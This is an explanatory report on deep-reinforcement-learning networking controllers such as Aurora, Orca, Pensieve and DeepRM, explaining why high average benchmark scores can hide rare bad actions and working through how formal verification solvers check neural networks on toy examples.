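# Unsafe actions of learned networking controllers, and the formal checks that find them

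## What is a learned networking controller, and how is it scored?

Software in computer networks and data centres constantly makes small decisions, such as how fast a sender should put packets on a link, which resolution a video player should request next, and which waiting job a cluster of machines should start. Engineers have long written the rules for these decisions by hand. One example is TCP Cubic, which sets the sending rate on Linux machines by default. From about 2016, researchers began to train deep neural networks for the same work by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. A learned networking controller is one of these trained neural networks, which takes in measurements and outputs the next action.

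In published benchmarks, many of these controllers matched or beat the handwritten rules on average. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) then tested three of them with formal verification, which searches mathematically through every input that fits a description instead of trying a sample. They found conditions in which some of the controllers took plainly undesirable actions. Understanding how both findings can be true of the same network requires knowing what these controllers compute and what number their designers trained them to maximise.

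### Reinforcement learning in brief

A controller works in steps. At each step it receives a state, meaning a list of measurements, often with a short history. It outputs an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number that says how well things went. The mapping from states to actions is the policy; in some systems it gives a probability for each possible action instead of one fixed choice. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

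E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019) tried γ = 0 in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* and got no useful policy. This makes sense for their task, because sending too fast fills a buffer now and loses packets later. E is the expectation, an average over the conditions drawn in training, so a very bad action in a rare condition barely changes it.

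The policy is a neural network rather than a table with one row per state, because such a table can be too large to store. The scheduling problem in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) has up to 2¹⁰⁰ pairs of state and action. Each neuron in the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. The results feed the next layer, and the last layer gives the action. The weights are adjustable, and networks used in networking often have few of them. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) suggests this is because experts have already condensed the raw traffic data into a handful of meaningful measurements, so the network has less work to do than one that reads images.

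The training loop of Mao and colleagues' scheduler shows how the weights change. The program runs the current policy 20 times on the same sequence of jobs. For every decision it adds up the rewards that followed (call the sum v) and subtracts b, the average of that sum over the 20 runs at the same moment. It then adjusts the weights θ:

θ ← θ + η·∇ log π(s, a)·(v − b)

The gradient term ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in weight space that raises the probability of action a in state s, and η is a small step size. The update makes an action more likely if it did better than average and less likely if it did worse. Other systems refine this method, for example by adding a second network that estimates the expected return and is used only during training. Once training stops and the weights stay fixed, the controller is an ordinary mathematical function, which is why a formal check can apply to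 it.

### Sending rates: Aurora and Orca

Congestion control is the task of choosing how fast to send data over a link shared by many senders. A sender cannot directly observe the link's capacity or the number of other senders, and has only the acknowledgements from its own receiver to go on. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast makes packets queue, arrive late, and eventually get dropped.

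Jay and colleagues built Aurora for this task. Its first version was called Custard, the name Kazak and colleagues use. Aurora divides time into short monitor intervals and computes three numbers for each. The latency gradient shows whether delay is rising or falling. The latency ratio is the interval's mean latency divided by the lowest mean latency in any interval of the connection so far. The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. On an uncongested link without loss, these are about 0, 1 and 1. Jay and colleagues chose ratios so that the same values would mean the same thing on fast and slow networks. The state holds the numbers from up to ten intervals, so up to 30 in all, and feeds two hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons.

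The output is one number, a, which changes the sending rate as follows:

- if a ≥ 0, new rate = old rate × (1 + α·a)
- if a < 0, new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − α·a)

The sign of the output a alone determines whether the sender speeds up or slows down. With α = 0.025, an output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5% and an output of −1 lowers it by about 2.4%. An output of +a followed by −a returns the rate exactly to its starting value. The small α damps oscillation but also makes Aurora slow to correct itself. At a steady output of 1, the rate takes about 28 intervals to double.

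Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. An extra tenth of a second of latency lowers the reward as much as a drop in throughput of 10 packets per second, and so does a loss rate of 5%. Aurora was trained in a simulator with a single sender, on links that carried 100 to 500 packets per second with 50 to 500 milliseconds of latency, queues of 2 to 2,981 packets and up to 5% random loss.

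Orca leaves more of the work to the handwritten rule. TCP Cubic keeps running underneath and adjusts the congestion window, the amount of data that may be in flight without an acknowledgement, at fine grain. At longer intervals a neural network corrects it. As Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, describe the system, the network outputs a number a between −1 and 1, and Orca sets

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

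An Orca output of 0 keeps the congestion window that Cubic proposes, −1 cuts it to a quarter, and 1 quadruples it. If Cubic proposes 100 packets, Orca can set the window anywhere from 25 to 400. The inputs are average throughput, loss rate, average queuing delay, the number of acknowledgements, the time since the last report and a smoothed round-trip time. The reward is essentially throughput minus a loss penalty, all divided by delay, and scaled by the best throughput and lowest delay on the link. Any delay within a set multiple of the minimum counts as minimal, so a short queue doesn't reduce the reward.

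### Video quality: Pensieve

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. The player picks a bitrate for each chunk and downloads it ahead of time into a buffer. A chunk at a higher bitrate looks better but takes longer to download, and if the buffer runs empty, the video freezes.

Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017), in *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, trained a neural network to choose the bitrate of the next video chunk. Its input state contains the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each available bitrate, the buffer level, the number of chunks left and the last bitrate. Their test video had six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, so the state had 25 numbers. The network outputs a probability for each bitrate.

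The reward is a quality-of-experience score. For a whole video, it equals the sum of the chunks' quality values, minus a penalty μ for every second of freezing, minus the size of each change in quality between neighbouring chunks. Mao and colleagues used three versions of the quality value. In the simplest, quality is the bitrate in megabits per second and μ is 4.3, so one second of freezing cancels the value of a whole chunk at the top bitrate. Another version uses the logarithm of the bitrate, on the assumption that viewers notice less improvement at higher bitrates. The third scores high-definition bitrates much higher than the rest. A simulator that tracks only chunks and the buffer ran the network through 100 hours of downloads in ten minutes.

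### Jobs in a cluster: DeepRM

DeepRM, the scheduler in Mao and colleagues' 2016 paper, decides which waiting job to start on a pool of processors and memory. Its state is a set of small grid images and a counter. Some images show how much of each resource is taken over the next 20 time steps, and others show the demands of the first ten waiting jobs. The counter gives the number of jobs waiting behind those ten. Its action is either to choose one of the ten jobs or to wait, which is called the "void" action. Its neural network has a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, but the size of the images brings the total to 89,451 adjustable parameters.

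Mao and colleagues wanted low slowdown, which they define as the time between a job's arrival and its completion, divided by the time the job itself needs. At every time step, each unfinished job of length T adds −1/T to the reward. A job that spends C steps in the system therefore adds −C/T in total, the negative of its slowdown, and with γ = 1 the return is minus the sum of all slowdowns. Each step of waiting lowers the return by 0.5 for a job of length 2 but only about 0.07 for a job of length 15, so holding back long jobs is penalized only lightly.

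If the network selects a job that does not fit, the simulator lets time pass, as it does after a void action. The reward does not distinguish between waiting and selecting an impossible job.

### What the original benchmarks reported

The three design papers compared their controllers with the rules that their authors regarded as the best of the day.

| Controller | Reported by | Rivals | Test | Average result |
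|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Jay and colleagues | TCP Cubic, BBR, PCC-Vivace, Copa, RemyCC | Emulated link whose capacity changes every five seconds, between 16 and 32 Mbps | Against Copa, 4.2% better throughput and 16% worse latency; no single overall gain |
| Pensieve | Mao and colleagues | Buffer-based, rate-based, BOLA, MPC, robustMPC | Over 30 hours of recorded broadband and 3G conditions | Average quality score 12.1% to 24.6% above the best rival |
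| DeepRM | Mao and colleagues | Shortest job first, Packer, Tetris* | Synthetic jobs at 130% of cluster capacity | Average slowdown 2.81, against 4.59 for Tetris*, 4.89 for shortest job first and 12.46 for Packer |

Aurora traded off throughput and latency on the changing link, and led on neither. It nearly matched the throughput of BBR, a rule that estimates the link's capacity and base delay, with much lower latency. It beat PCC-Vivace on both measures, but Copa's latency was lower still. One rival, RemyCC, is not strictly handwritten, because an optimiser computed it from stated assumptions about the network. Aurora had trained only on links of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second, yet Jay and colleagues measured near-full use of links from 1 to 128 megabits per second. It did poorly at 1 millisecond of latency, where noise from real packet processing, absent in training, was as large as the delay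 itself.

The strongest algorithms compared with Pensieve were MPC, which plans the next five chunks from a throughput forecast, and robustMPC, which makes that forecast more conservative after recent errors. Mao and colleagues kept only network recordings with average throughput below 6 megabits per second and minimum throughput above 0.2, because outside that range the right choice is often trivial. This filter makes sense for telling good algorithms apart, but it also removed many of the cases where the correct bitrate is obvious. Since 80% of the same collection was used for training, the network had little training on those cases either.

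DeepRM's lead of almost 40% over Tetris*, a rule that balances favoring short jobs against packing jobs tightly, was measured on an overloaded cluster. Across the full range of loads, Mao and colleagues claimed only that DeepRM was comparable to the heuristics and often better. They traced the gain to the jobs it held back. At 110% load, the scheduler held back a job it had room for in 23.4% of time steps, and that job was almost always long. This left resources free for arriving short jobs, which were four times as numerous. The average improved while long jobs waited longer, as one would expect from the reward.

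Yang and colleagues assess Orca in general terms, counting it among the neural controllers that frequently outperform classical ones in typical network environments. All these scores compare particular trained networks with rivals from about 2016 to 2020, so they are little evidence of how a comparison today would turn out.

### Learned controllers in 2025 and 2026

Aurora has become a standard example of reinforcement learning for congestion control. Kashyap (2025) used it this way in an Intel talk at a Linux networking conference. The obstacles he listed were practical: the computation needed for each decision, and the interface between the operating system's kernel and the ordinary programs outside it.

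Mbrice and Liu (2026) retrained the Aurora controller in a simplified simulator for a student course report, *Fair-Aurora*. On a link that switches between 20 and 40 megabits per second, they measured 93.8% use of capacity, against 65.5% for Cubic. This roughly confirms the result of Jay and colleagues, who had plotted such a run without stating a percentage, but it comes from a single 25-second trace. When the retrained Aurora shared a link with one Cubic flow, it took 9.5 times Cubic's throughput. Jay and colleagues had warned that their controller might be unfriendly to ordinary TCP, but their main tests ran one sender at a time, and such tests cannot measure a controller's effect on competing traffic.

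Newer designs borrow more from handwritten rules. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe three of them in *CCLab*. Sage learns a policy offline from recorded runs of many existing algorithms. In MLACC, a trained model only estimates how busy the link is, and a fixed rule sets the rate. Canopy follows Orca's design and builds formal verification into the training. *CCLab* presents wide deployment in real networks as still to come, and robustness as the question to settle first.

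Chen and colleagues' own experiments favour the learned controllers. They trained an adversary to vary a link's bandwidth, within limits, so as to hurt each controller as much as possible. Bandwidth use fell by 7% for Canopy and 12% for Orca, compared with 17% to 19% for TCP Vegas, TCP Illinois and Cubic, and 30% for TCP LP, a variant that yields to other traffic. The evidence is limited, because it covers two learned controllers in one emulator set-up and the figures are again averages over whole runs. Still, Orca and Canopy maintained their overall performance better than Cubic did under these conditions, so the case against learned controllers has to rest on particular bad actions.

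## Why can a high average score hide a bad action?

Suppose a handwritten rule scores 100 in every episode, where an episode is one complete run, such as one video or one connection. A learned controller scores 110 in 99.9% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average is 0.999 × 110 = 109.89, almost ten points higher than the rule's. The controller's average would drop below 100 only if it failed in more than one episode in eleven.

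A benchmark may also miss the failures. If episodes are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that none of n episodes fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37%. With no failures, the measured average is 110. One failure lowers it to 109.89 and three lower it to 109.67, so a reader who sees only averages would not notice either change.

The result depends on the score given to a failure. If a failure scored −100,000 instead of 0, the learned controller's true average would be 9.89, far below the handwritten rule's. A test of 1,000 episodes would still have a 37% chance of containing no failures and averaging 110. A high average can therefore hide a failure because the penalty is too small to change the score much, or because the failure is too rare to appear in the test.

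In networking, a single bad action often does very little harm. Mbrice and Liu trained their copy of Aurora in episodes of 400 monitor intervals. One needless cut lowers the sending rate by at most 2.4%, and if the next decision reverses it, the episode loses about 0.006% of its throughput. Training relies on differences in return, so a loss this small leaves it almost nothing to correct. Repeating the mistake for a whole episode loses far more throughput, but only in the episodes where that happens.

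### How much a clean test proves

The formula also works in reverse. After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such luck would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

A thousand clean episodes are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, three times the actual rate in the example. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean episodes. The approximation needs a large n, so small tests require the exact formula. Jay and colleagues ran each algorithm at least five times on their changing link, two minutes per run. That may be enough to compare average throughput, but by the exact formula, five clean runs would exclude only failure rates above 45%.

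Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, state the same relation as a limit: for small p, the chance of seeing no failure in c/p episodes approaches e⁻ᶜ. At c = 3 it is 5%, and at c = 2 it is 13.5%. (They put the chance at c = 2 above 50%, which doesn't follow from their formula. It exceeds 50% only when c is below about 0.7.)

Both calculations assume that the test episodes are independent and drawn from the conditions that matter. A thousand decisions within one connection don't count as a thousand independent tests, because each state depends on the ones before it.

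### Random tests of trained agents

Uesato and colleagues measured how badly random testing does at finding failures in two kinds of simulated agent. One drove a racing car and failed if it hit a wall, and the other controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell. They trained each humanoid agent for fewer than 300,000 episodes. The median agent of the five they tested failed about once in 110,000 episodes, so a 95% chance of seeing even one failure required more than 300,000 test episodes, more than the agent was trained for.

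A directed search found failures in far fewer episodes. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether the agent would fail. They trained it on records of earlier, weaker versions of the same agent, which had failed more often and so supplied more examples. When they tested the starting poses with the highest predicted risk, they needed about 33 episodes to find a failure in the median humanoid agent. For the car, they needed 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The failures were rare overall but concentrated in starting conditions that a network could learn to recognise.

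Testing only hard cases overstates the failure rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each failure at starting condition x by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of x in ordinary operation and q(x) is its probability in the harder test. Using this method, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for plain random testing.

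They also compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 of them had never failed. In a longer measurement of 160,000 episodes per version, only two of the 50 never failed, so at least 34 of those 36 versions did have failures. The last version was not the safest, although average return usually rises during training.

These rates don't carry over to Aurora or Pensieve. Uesato and colleagues made both kinds of agent more robust than usual to study rare failures, and neither kind controls a network. Their search also relies on the final agent failing in ways similar to earlier, weaker versions of it.

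Later work addresses the same problem. *ProbTest* (2025) describes a method that calculates how many test runs are needed to find a failure with a stated probability, provided that failures are at least as common as a rate the tester sets in advance. In one of its reinforcement-learning cases, the trained policy broke a requirement in about 0.1% of runs, and the method found a violation in 99 of 100 attempts. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tries the most difficult tasks first instead of sampling uniformly, on the assumption that failing cases lie close together. For agents built on language models, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-billion failure can still happen many times when a billion people run agents continuously.

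### States that training rarely visits

Sampling theory explains how a failure stays hidden, but not why the trained network has it. One reason is that training never reached the states where the network fails. The network still outputs an action in those states, using weights fitted to other states. Yang and colleagues explain Orca's bad decisions this way. Orca learned from a large but finite set of network traces, and they argue that a poor reward would have corrected its mistakes if it had met the same inputs in training. This is only partly convincing, because in the opening example training does reach the failing region, about once in 1,000 episodes, and a policy that neglects it still loses only 0.11 points of average score.

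The simulator's settings largely determine which states a controller encounters in training. Jay and colleagues started each Aurora run at 30% to 150% of the link's capacity, with at most 5% random loss. Even at the highest starting rate, roughly two thirds of the packets get through once the queue is full. Losing half of them would require the controller itself to raise the rate to nearly twice the capacity, which takes ten or more maximum increases in a row. A controller that has begun to learn its task is unlikely to do that, so it gets little practice with heavy loss.

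In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) trained more than 100 Aurora networks that differed only in the random seed, and kept 16 that earned a high average reward under the usual training conditions. They then tested these 16 on a link with a shallow buffer, where the controllers started sending at up to eight times the link's capacity, as might happen when available bandwidth suddenly collapses. At eight times the capacity, about seven packets in eight are lost. Only 7 of the 16 controllers performed well under these conditions.

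All 16 Aurora controllers had scored well on the measure their designers would normally use to choose among them. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) makes the general point that a tester cannot infer from similar rewards that models will behave similarly on safety requirements. The Aurora experiment is a fairly clean example because all the controllers had the same architecture and training procedure.

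### When a rare region becomes common

The controller from the earlier example scores 110 almost everywhere and 0 in one region. In training, 0.1% of episodes fall in that region. If a network operator deploys the controller where the share is 10%, its average drops to 99, which is below the handwritten rule's average. At 30%, the average is 77. The average falls because more episodes land in the region where the controller scores 0, even though the network's weights have not changed.

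The sampling bound changes in the same way. If no condition is more than c times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most c times the rate in testing. With c = 100, the bound from 3,000 episodes without a failure rises from 0.1% to 10%. If deployment includes conditions that never occurred in testing, no finite c exists and the test gives no bound on the failure rate in deployment.

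Eliyahu and colleagues stress that the standard theory of generalization has the same limit. Its guarantees about a model's performance apply to new examples from the training distribution, and they no longer hold when the examples in deployment come from a significantly different one. In congestion control the two distributions usually differ, because designers train on synthetic links and hope for good results on real ones. Training on the live network helps only until a route changes or new traffic arrives.

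The controller's own actions can also cause the mismatch, because a learned policy may steer the system into states that it did not explore in training (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020, *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*). *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) describes a related effect in programs that language models write to simulate games. Random play almost never triggers certain rules, so a program can get those rules wrong and still pass random tests, while a competent player goes directly to the situations where they apply.

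Rotman and colleagues tested how well Pensieve performs when conditions differ from those it was trained on. They used six collections of network conditions: recordings from a Norwegian 3G network and a Belgian 4G network, and four synthetic sets in which throughput followed a simple probability distribution. They trained Pensieve on each collection, tested it on all six, and compared it with a simple rule that picks the bitrate from the buffer level. Pensieve beat the rule in all six cases where training and test conditions matched. It did worse than the rule in most of the 30 mismatched combinations, and in some it did worse than choosing bitrates at random.

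The synthetic sets are a harsh test because they draw each throughput value independently of the last, and throughput on real links rarely varies that way. The scores are also averages, so they show that Pensieve did badly but not which decisions were wrong. Still, the ranking of the two methods reversed in most of the mismatched cases, which an evaluation on matching data would not have shown.

A mismatch between training and real links doesn't always hurt performance. Aurora handled links far faster than those in its training, probably because its ratio inputs make the states on a fast link look much like those on a slow one. The mismatch matters when it leads the controller into unfamiliar states, and link speed alone is a poor guide to whether that will happen. Aurora's poor result at very low latency is more worrying, because Jay and colleagues expected many Internet connections to have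 much lower latency than any link in the training.

### Rewards that punish one error more than its opposite

A controller can choose a bad action even in a state it visited often during training, if the reward penalizes one kind of error much more than the other. Under Pensieve's simplest reward, choosing the lowest bitrate instead of the highest lowers a chunk's score by 4 points, while a four-second freeze lowers it by 17.2. If nothing else mattered, the highest bitrate would be worth choosing only when the chance of such a freeze was below about 23%.

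The reward therefore favors caution when the link's speed is uncertain, but the network makes a mistake if it is just as cautious when the link is clearly fast. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest that the heavy penalty for freezing explains which of their requirements Pensieve met and which it broke, though they call this speculation and did not test it by retraining Pensieve with a different penalty.

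*A Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based TCP Congestion Control Algorithm* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its designers varied the weight on delay in the reward. With a high penalty, the trained agent became overly conservative and left bandwidth unused. They then settled on a value that let it fill the link while keeping delay below that of rival algorithms. In this case, an unbalanced reward made the controller favor one goal at the expense of another, though the evidence comes from tuning in a single simulator rather than a controlled study.

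Aurora's reward also gives packet loss less weight relative to throughput on faster links. Losing half of all packets subtracts 1,000 points on any link, while full throughput adds 1,000 points on the slowest training link and 5,000 on the fastest. Jay and colleagues chose the weights to balance throughput and latency for their training ranges. Mbrice and Liu kept both the weights and the ranges in 2026.

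### Covering every input instead of sampling

An average score and a formal check are answers to different questions:

- **Average:** what is the sum, over all conditions x, of (probability of x) × (score in x)?
- **Formal check:** is the action acceptable for every input x in region R?

The second question does not involve probability. If R includes the failing conditions from the opening example, a formal check that runs to completion returns a failing input, whether those conditions account for 10% of episodes, 0.1% or one in a billion. A random test becomes less likely to find the failure as those conditions get rarer.

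If a check shows that the action is right for every input in R, the action is right under any distribution of those inputs, including ones nobody foresaw. Amir and colleagues count this as a main advantage of verification over tests on chosen distributions. The result therefore still holds when the controller moves from the simulator to a real network, where a sampling bound may not. It covers only inputs in R and the one requirement checked, so a controller could pass and still have poor throughput.

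A formal check does not measure how often a failure will occur. A counterexample is a single input, and the chance of meeting exactly that input may be practically zero. These neural networks compute continuous functions, so if the output is strictly on the wrong side of a threshold at one input, nearby inputs fail too. But the region of failing inputs may be very small, or may contain only inputs that real traffic never produces.

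*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) approximates the size of the unsafe patch by sampling points in a region around the current state and calculating the share with unsafe decisions. That share is useful for comparing two networks, but it isn't the failure rate in operation. If 20% of the region's volume gives wrong actions, almost all real traffic could fall within that 20%, or almost none.

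How often a controller takes a bad action has to be measured in the network where it will run. If 2% of its decisions there fall in the region where a formal check found a wrong action, that action can affect at most 2% of decisions, and perhaps none. Finding out whether the counterexamples in Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM occur in practice requires trials in emulated or live networks.

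## How does a requirement become a question that a solver can answer?

A formal check needs a requirement that leaves nothing to interpretation. "Aurora should slow down on an overloaded link" has to become a statement about the numbers that enter the network and the number that comes out. Kazak and colleagues wrote their requirements as verification queries, the usual format for neural networks, and Eliyahu and colleagues later did the same. A query has three parts:

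- N, the trained network with its weights fixed
- P, a condition on the input x
- Q, a condition on the output N(x)

A program called a solver then looks for an input x that makes both P(x) and Q(N(x)) true. Q usually describes a violation of the requirement, so such an input is a counterexample. If the solver finds one, it returns SAT (short for "satisfiable") along with the input. If it returns UNSAT, no such input exists, so the requirement holds for every input that meets P.

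For the overloaded link, P could require that Aurora's sending ratio was at least 2 in each of the last ten intervals, meaning the receiver acknowledged at most half of the packets, and that each latency input was within a given range. Aurora slows down only if its output a is negative, so Q is a ≥ 0. The last step of Pensieve's network, softmax, turns six raw scores into the probabilities of the six bitrates without changing their order. The check can therefore skip softmax and express "the top bitrate is the most likely choice" as five inequalities, each comparing the top bitrate's score with one of the others.

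If the conditions in P contradict each other by mistake, no input meets them, and the solver returns a misleading UNSAT whatever the network does. A sensible precaution is to confirm first that at least one input meets P.

### A network small enough to check by hand

The network below, adapted from an example by Eliyahu and colleagues, has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. ReLU(x) means max(0, x), so a neuron passes on a positive value unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

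- a₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1)
- a₂ = ReLU(−5x₁ + x₂ + 2)
- b₁ = ReLU(−2a₁ + a₂ + 1)
- b₂ = ReLU(3a₁ − 3)
- y = b₁ − 2b₂

Suppose the requirement is that y is always positive. P then allows every input, and Q is y ≤ 0. At the input (1, 1), a₁ is 4 and a₂ is ReLU(−2) = 0. Then b₁ = ReLU(−7) = 0 and b₂ = ReLU(9) = 9, so y = −18. The result is SAT, and this input is a counterexample to the requirement.

Now suppose that both inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the requirement is that y stays below 10, so Q becomes y ≥ 10. Interval arithmetic can prove that the requirement holds, which trying inputs one by one could never do. It computes the smallest and largest value each neuron could have, given the ranges in the layer before.

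| Quantity | Range before ReLU | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −2 to 4 | 0 to 4 |
| a₂ | −4 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| b₁ | −7 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
| b₂ | −3 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
| y | −18 to 9 | no ReLU |

The output cannot exceed 9, so the result is UNSAT and the requirement holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the square.

The interval bound of 9 can't prove a stricter requirement, that y stay below 8.2. The requirement does hold, because the true maximum is 8, at the input (−1, 0). The bound is too high because the interval calculation combines the smallest a₁ with the largest a₂, and no single input produces both. The neuron a₂ reaches 8 only at (−1, 1), where a₁ is 2. Three kinds of solver can prove the stricter requirement for the toy network: satisfiability modulo theories, mixed-integer programming, and bound propagation with branch and bound. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026) ran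 their queries on all three kinds in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*.

### Splitting into cases

Kazak and colleagues and Eliyahu and colleagues both used Marabou, a solver based on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. Each ReLU neuron is either off (its input is at most 0 and it outputs 0) or on (it outputs its input unchanged). Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear, and standard methods quickly determine whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

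To check whether y can reach 8.2 in the toy network, start with a₁:

1. If a₁ is off, then x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 ≤ 0. Since x₁ is at least −1, x₂ cannot be positive, so a₂ is at most 7. With a₁ = 0, b₂ is also 0, and y = a₂ + 1, which is at most 8.
2. If a₁ is on and a₂ is off, b₁ is at most 1, and so is y.
3. If both are on, the input to b₁ is −7x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. Because a₁ is on, x₂ is at least −(1 + x₁)/2, which limits that input to 2.5 − 5.5x₁. This is at most 8, and so is y.

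Every case contradicts y ≥ 8.2, so the result is UNSAT. Four neurons have 16 possible on/off patterns, but three cases were enough. The *Marabou Tutorial* slides describe the general procedure as a search tree that can grow to roughly 2ⁿ branches for n neurons. Marabou keeps the tree small by postponing splits and computing bounds that show some neurons are always on or always off.

### Turning neurons into switches

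Mixed-integer programming gives each neuron a switch z that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with input q between l and u, where l is negative and u positive, four inequalities describe the output a:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ q, a ≤ u·z, a ≤ q − l·(1 − z)

Setting z = 0 forces a = 0, and setting z = 1 forces a = q. An optimiser such as the commercial program Gurobi can then search for the largest possible y.

The optimiser first lets the switches take fractional values. This makes the problem easy to solve, but the resulting estimate may be higher than the true maximum, though never lower. With the ranges from the table, the estimate for the toy network is 8.625. The optimiser then fixes switches one at a time. With a₂ off, y is at most 4.5. With a₂ on, the estimate falls to about 8.44. With a₂ on and b₁ off, y is at most 0, and with both on, its maximum is exactly 8. The maximum over all cases is therefore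 8, which answers the query for any threshold, including 8.2.

### Replacing each neuron with two lines

The third approach avoids exact case analysis for as long as it can. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain it in a tutorial on the solver they help to develop. When a neuron's input q can be negative or positive, the solver replaces ReLU(q) with a line below it and a line above it:

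α·q ≤ ReLU(q) ≤ u·(q − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

The solver then works backwards from the output, substituting the lines until only the original inputs remain. In the toy network y is never larger than b₁, so an upper bound on the input to b₁, which is −2a₁ + a₂ + 1, is enough. Here a₁ has a minus sign, so its lower line applies, while a₂ needs its upper line. The input to b₁ is therefore at most

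−2α·(x₁ + 2x₂ + 1) + ⅔·(−5x₁ + x₂ + 6) + 1

With α = 0, the maximum is 9, the same as with intervals. With α = 1/6, the x₂ terms cancel and leave (14 − 11x₁)/3, which is at most about 8.33. This bound is tighter because the formula accounts for a₁ and a₂ depending on the same inputs. The solver is named partly for its search for good values of α.

A bound of 8.33 is still above 8.2, so the solver cuts the input range in two and bounds each part separately. This is the "branch" in branch and bound. One rule from Li and colleagues is to cut the input with the largest product of its coefficient in the bound and the width of its range. Since x₂ has dropped out of the bound, that input is x₁. For x₁ between 0 and 1, simple intervals already show that y is at most 4. For x₁ between −1 and 0, the input to a₂ is always positive, so the neuron stays on and needs no approximation. Choosing α = ¼ then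 gives a bound of 2.5 − 5.5x₁, which is at most 8. The bounds on both halves are below 8.2, so the proof is complete.

In practice, the solver first looks for a counterexample by gradient descent, moving many trial inputs towards a violation and pulling them back if they leave the allowed range. If that fails, it computes bounds for the whole range. It splits the range into pieces only if those bounds are too loose. Graphics processors can bound tens of thousands of these pieces at once.

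Li and colleagues argue that SMT and mixed-integer methods scale less well because they make little use of graphics processors. They have an interest in that conclusion, but results from an annual competition for such solvers support it, at least for large networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the main track, solving 3,164 of 3,373 queries. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Marabou did not enter in 2026, so the ranking does not compare it directly with the winner. Zangooei and colleagues compared solvers of all three kinds on real controllers, and this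 report covers that comparison alongside their search for failures.

The competition also shows how much splitting contributes. One entrant, SuperSimple, only searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, without splitting anything. It solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, which are about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs. Three other tools, including alpha-beta-CROWN, solved all 186.

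### Why a solver can run out of time

Kazak and colleagues point out that these queries are decidable, meaning that a solver with enough time and memory will always reach an answer. This is often not true of questions about ordinary programs. But the problem is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of equally hard problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

One of those problems is 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or not q or r". Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that turns 3-SAT problems into ReLU networks. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the total is 0 only when every clause is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, so each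 variable gets two more neurons that compute ReLU(p) − 2·ReLU(p − ½), which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Adding these results over all variables gives a second total. Some input makes both totals 0 exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

A solver that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and most computer scientists doubt that such a solver exists. The *Marabou Tutorial* credits the hardness proof for ReLU networks to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange (2021). The problem is no harder than 3-SAT, because anyone who guesses the right on/off pattern only has to solve a set of linear inequalities.

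These results concern the worst case, and ordinary networks are often much easier to check. The original ACAS Xu checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed about two minutes per query, and three tools finished every query. Some of that gain comes from faster hardware, but no computer could have tried all 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns of 300 neurons.

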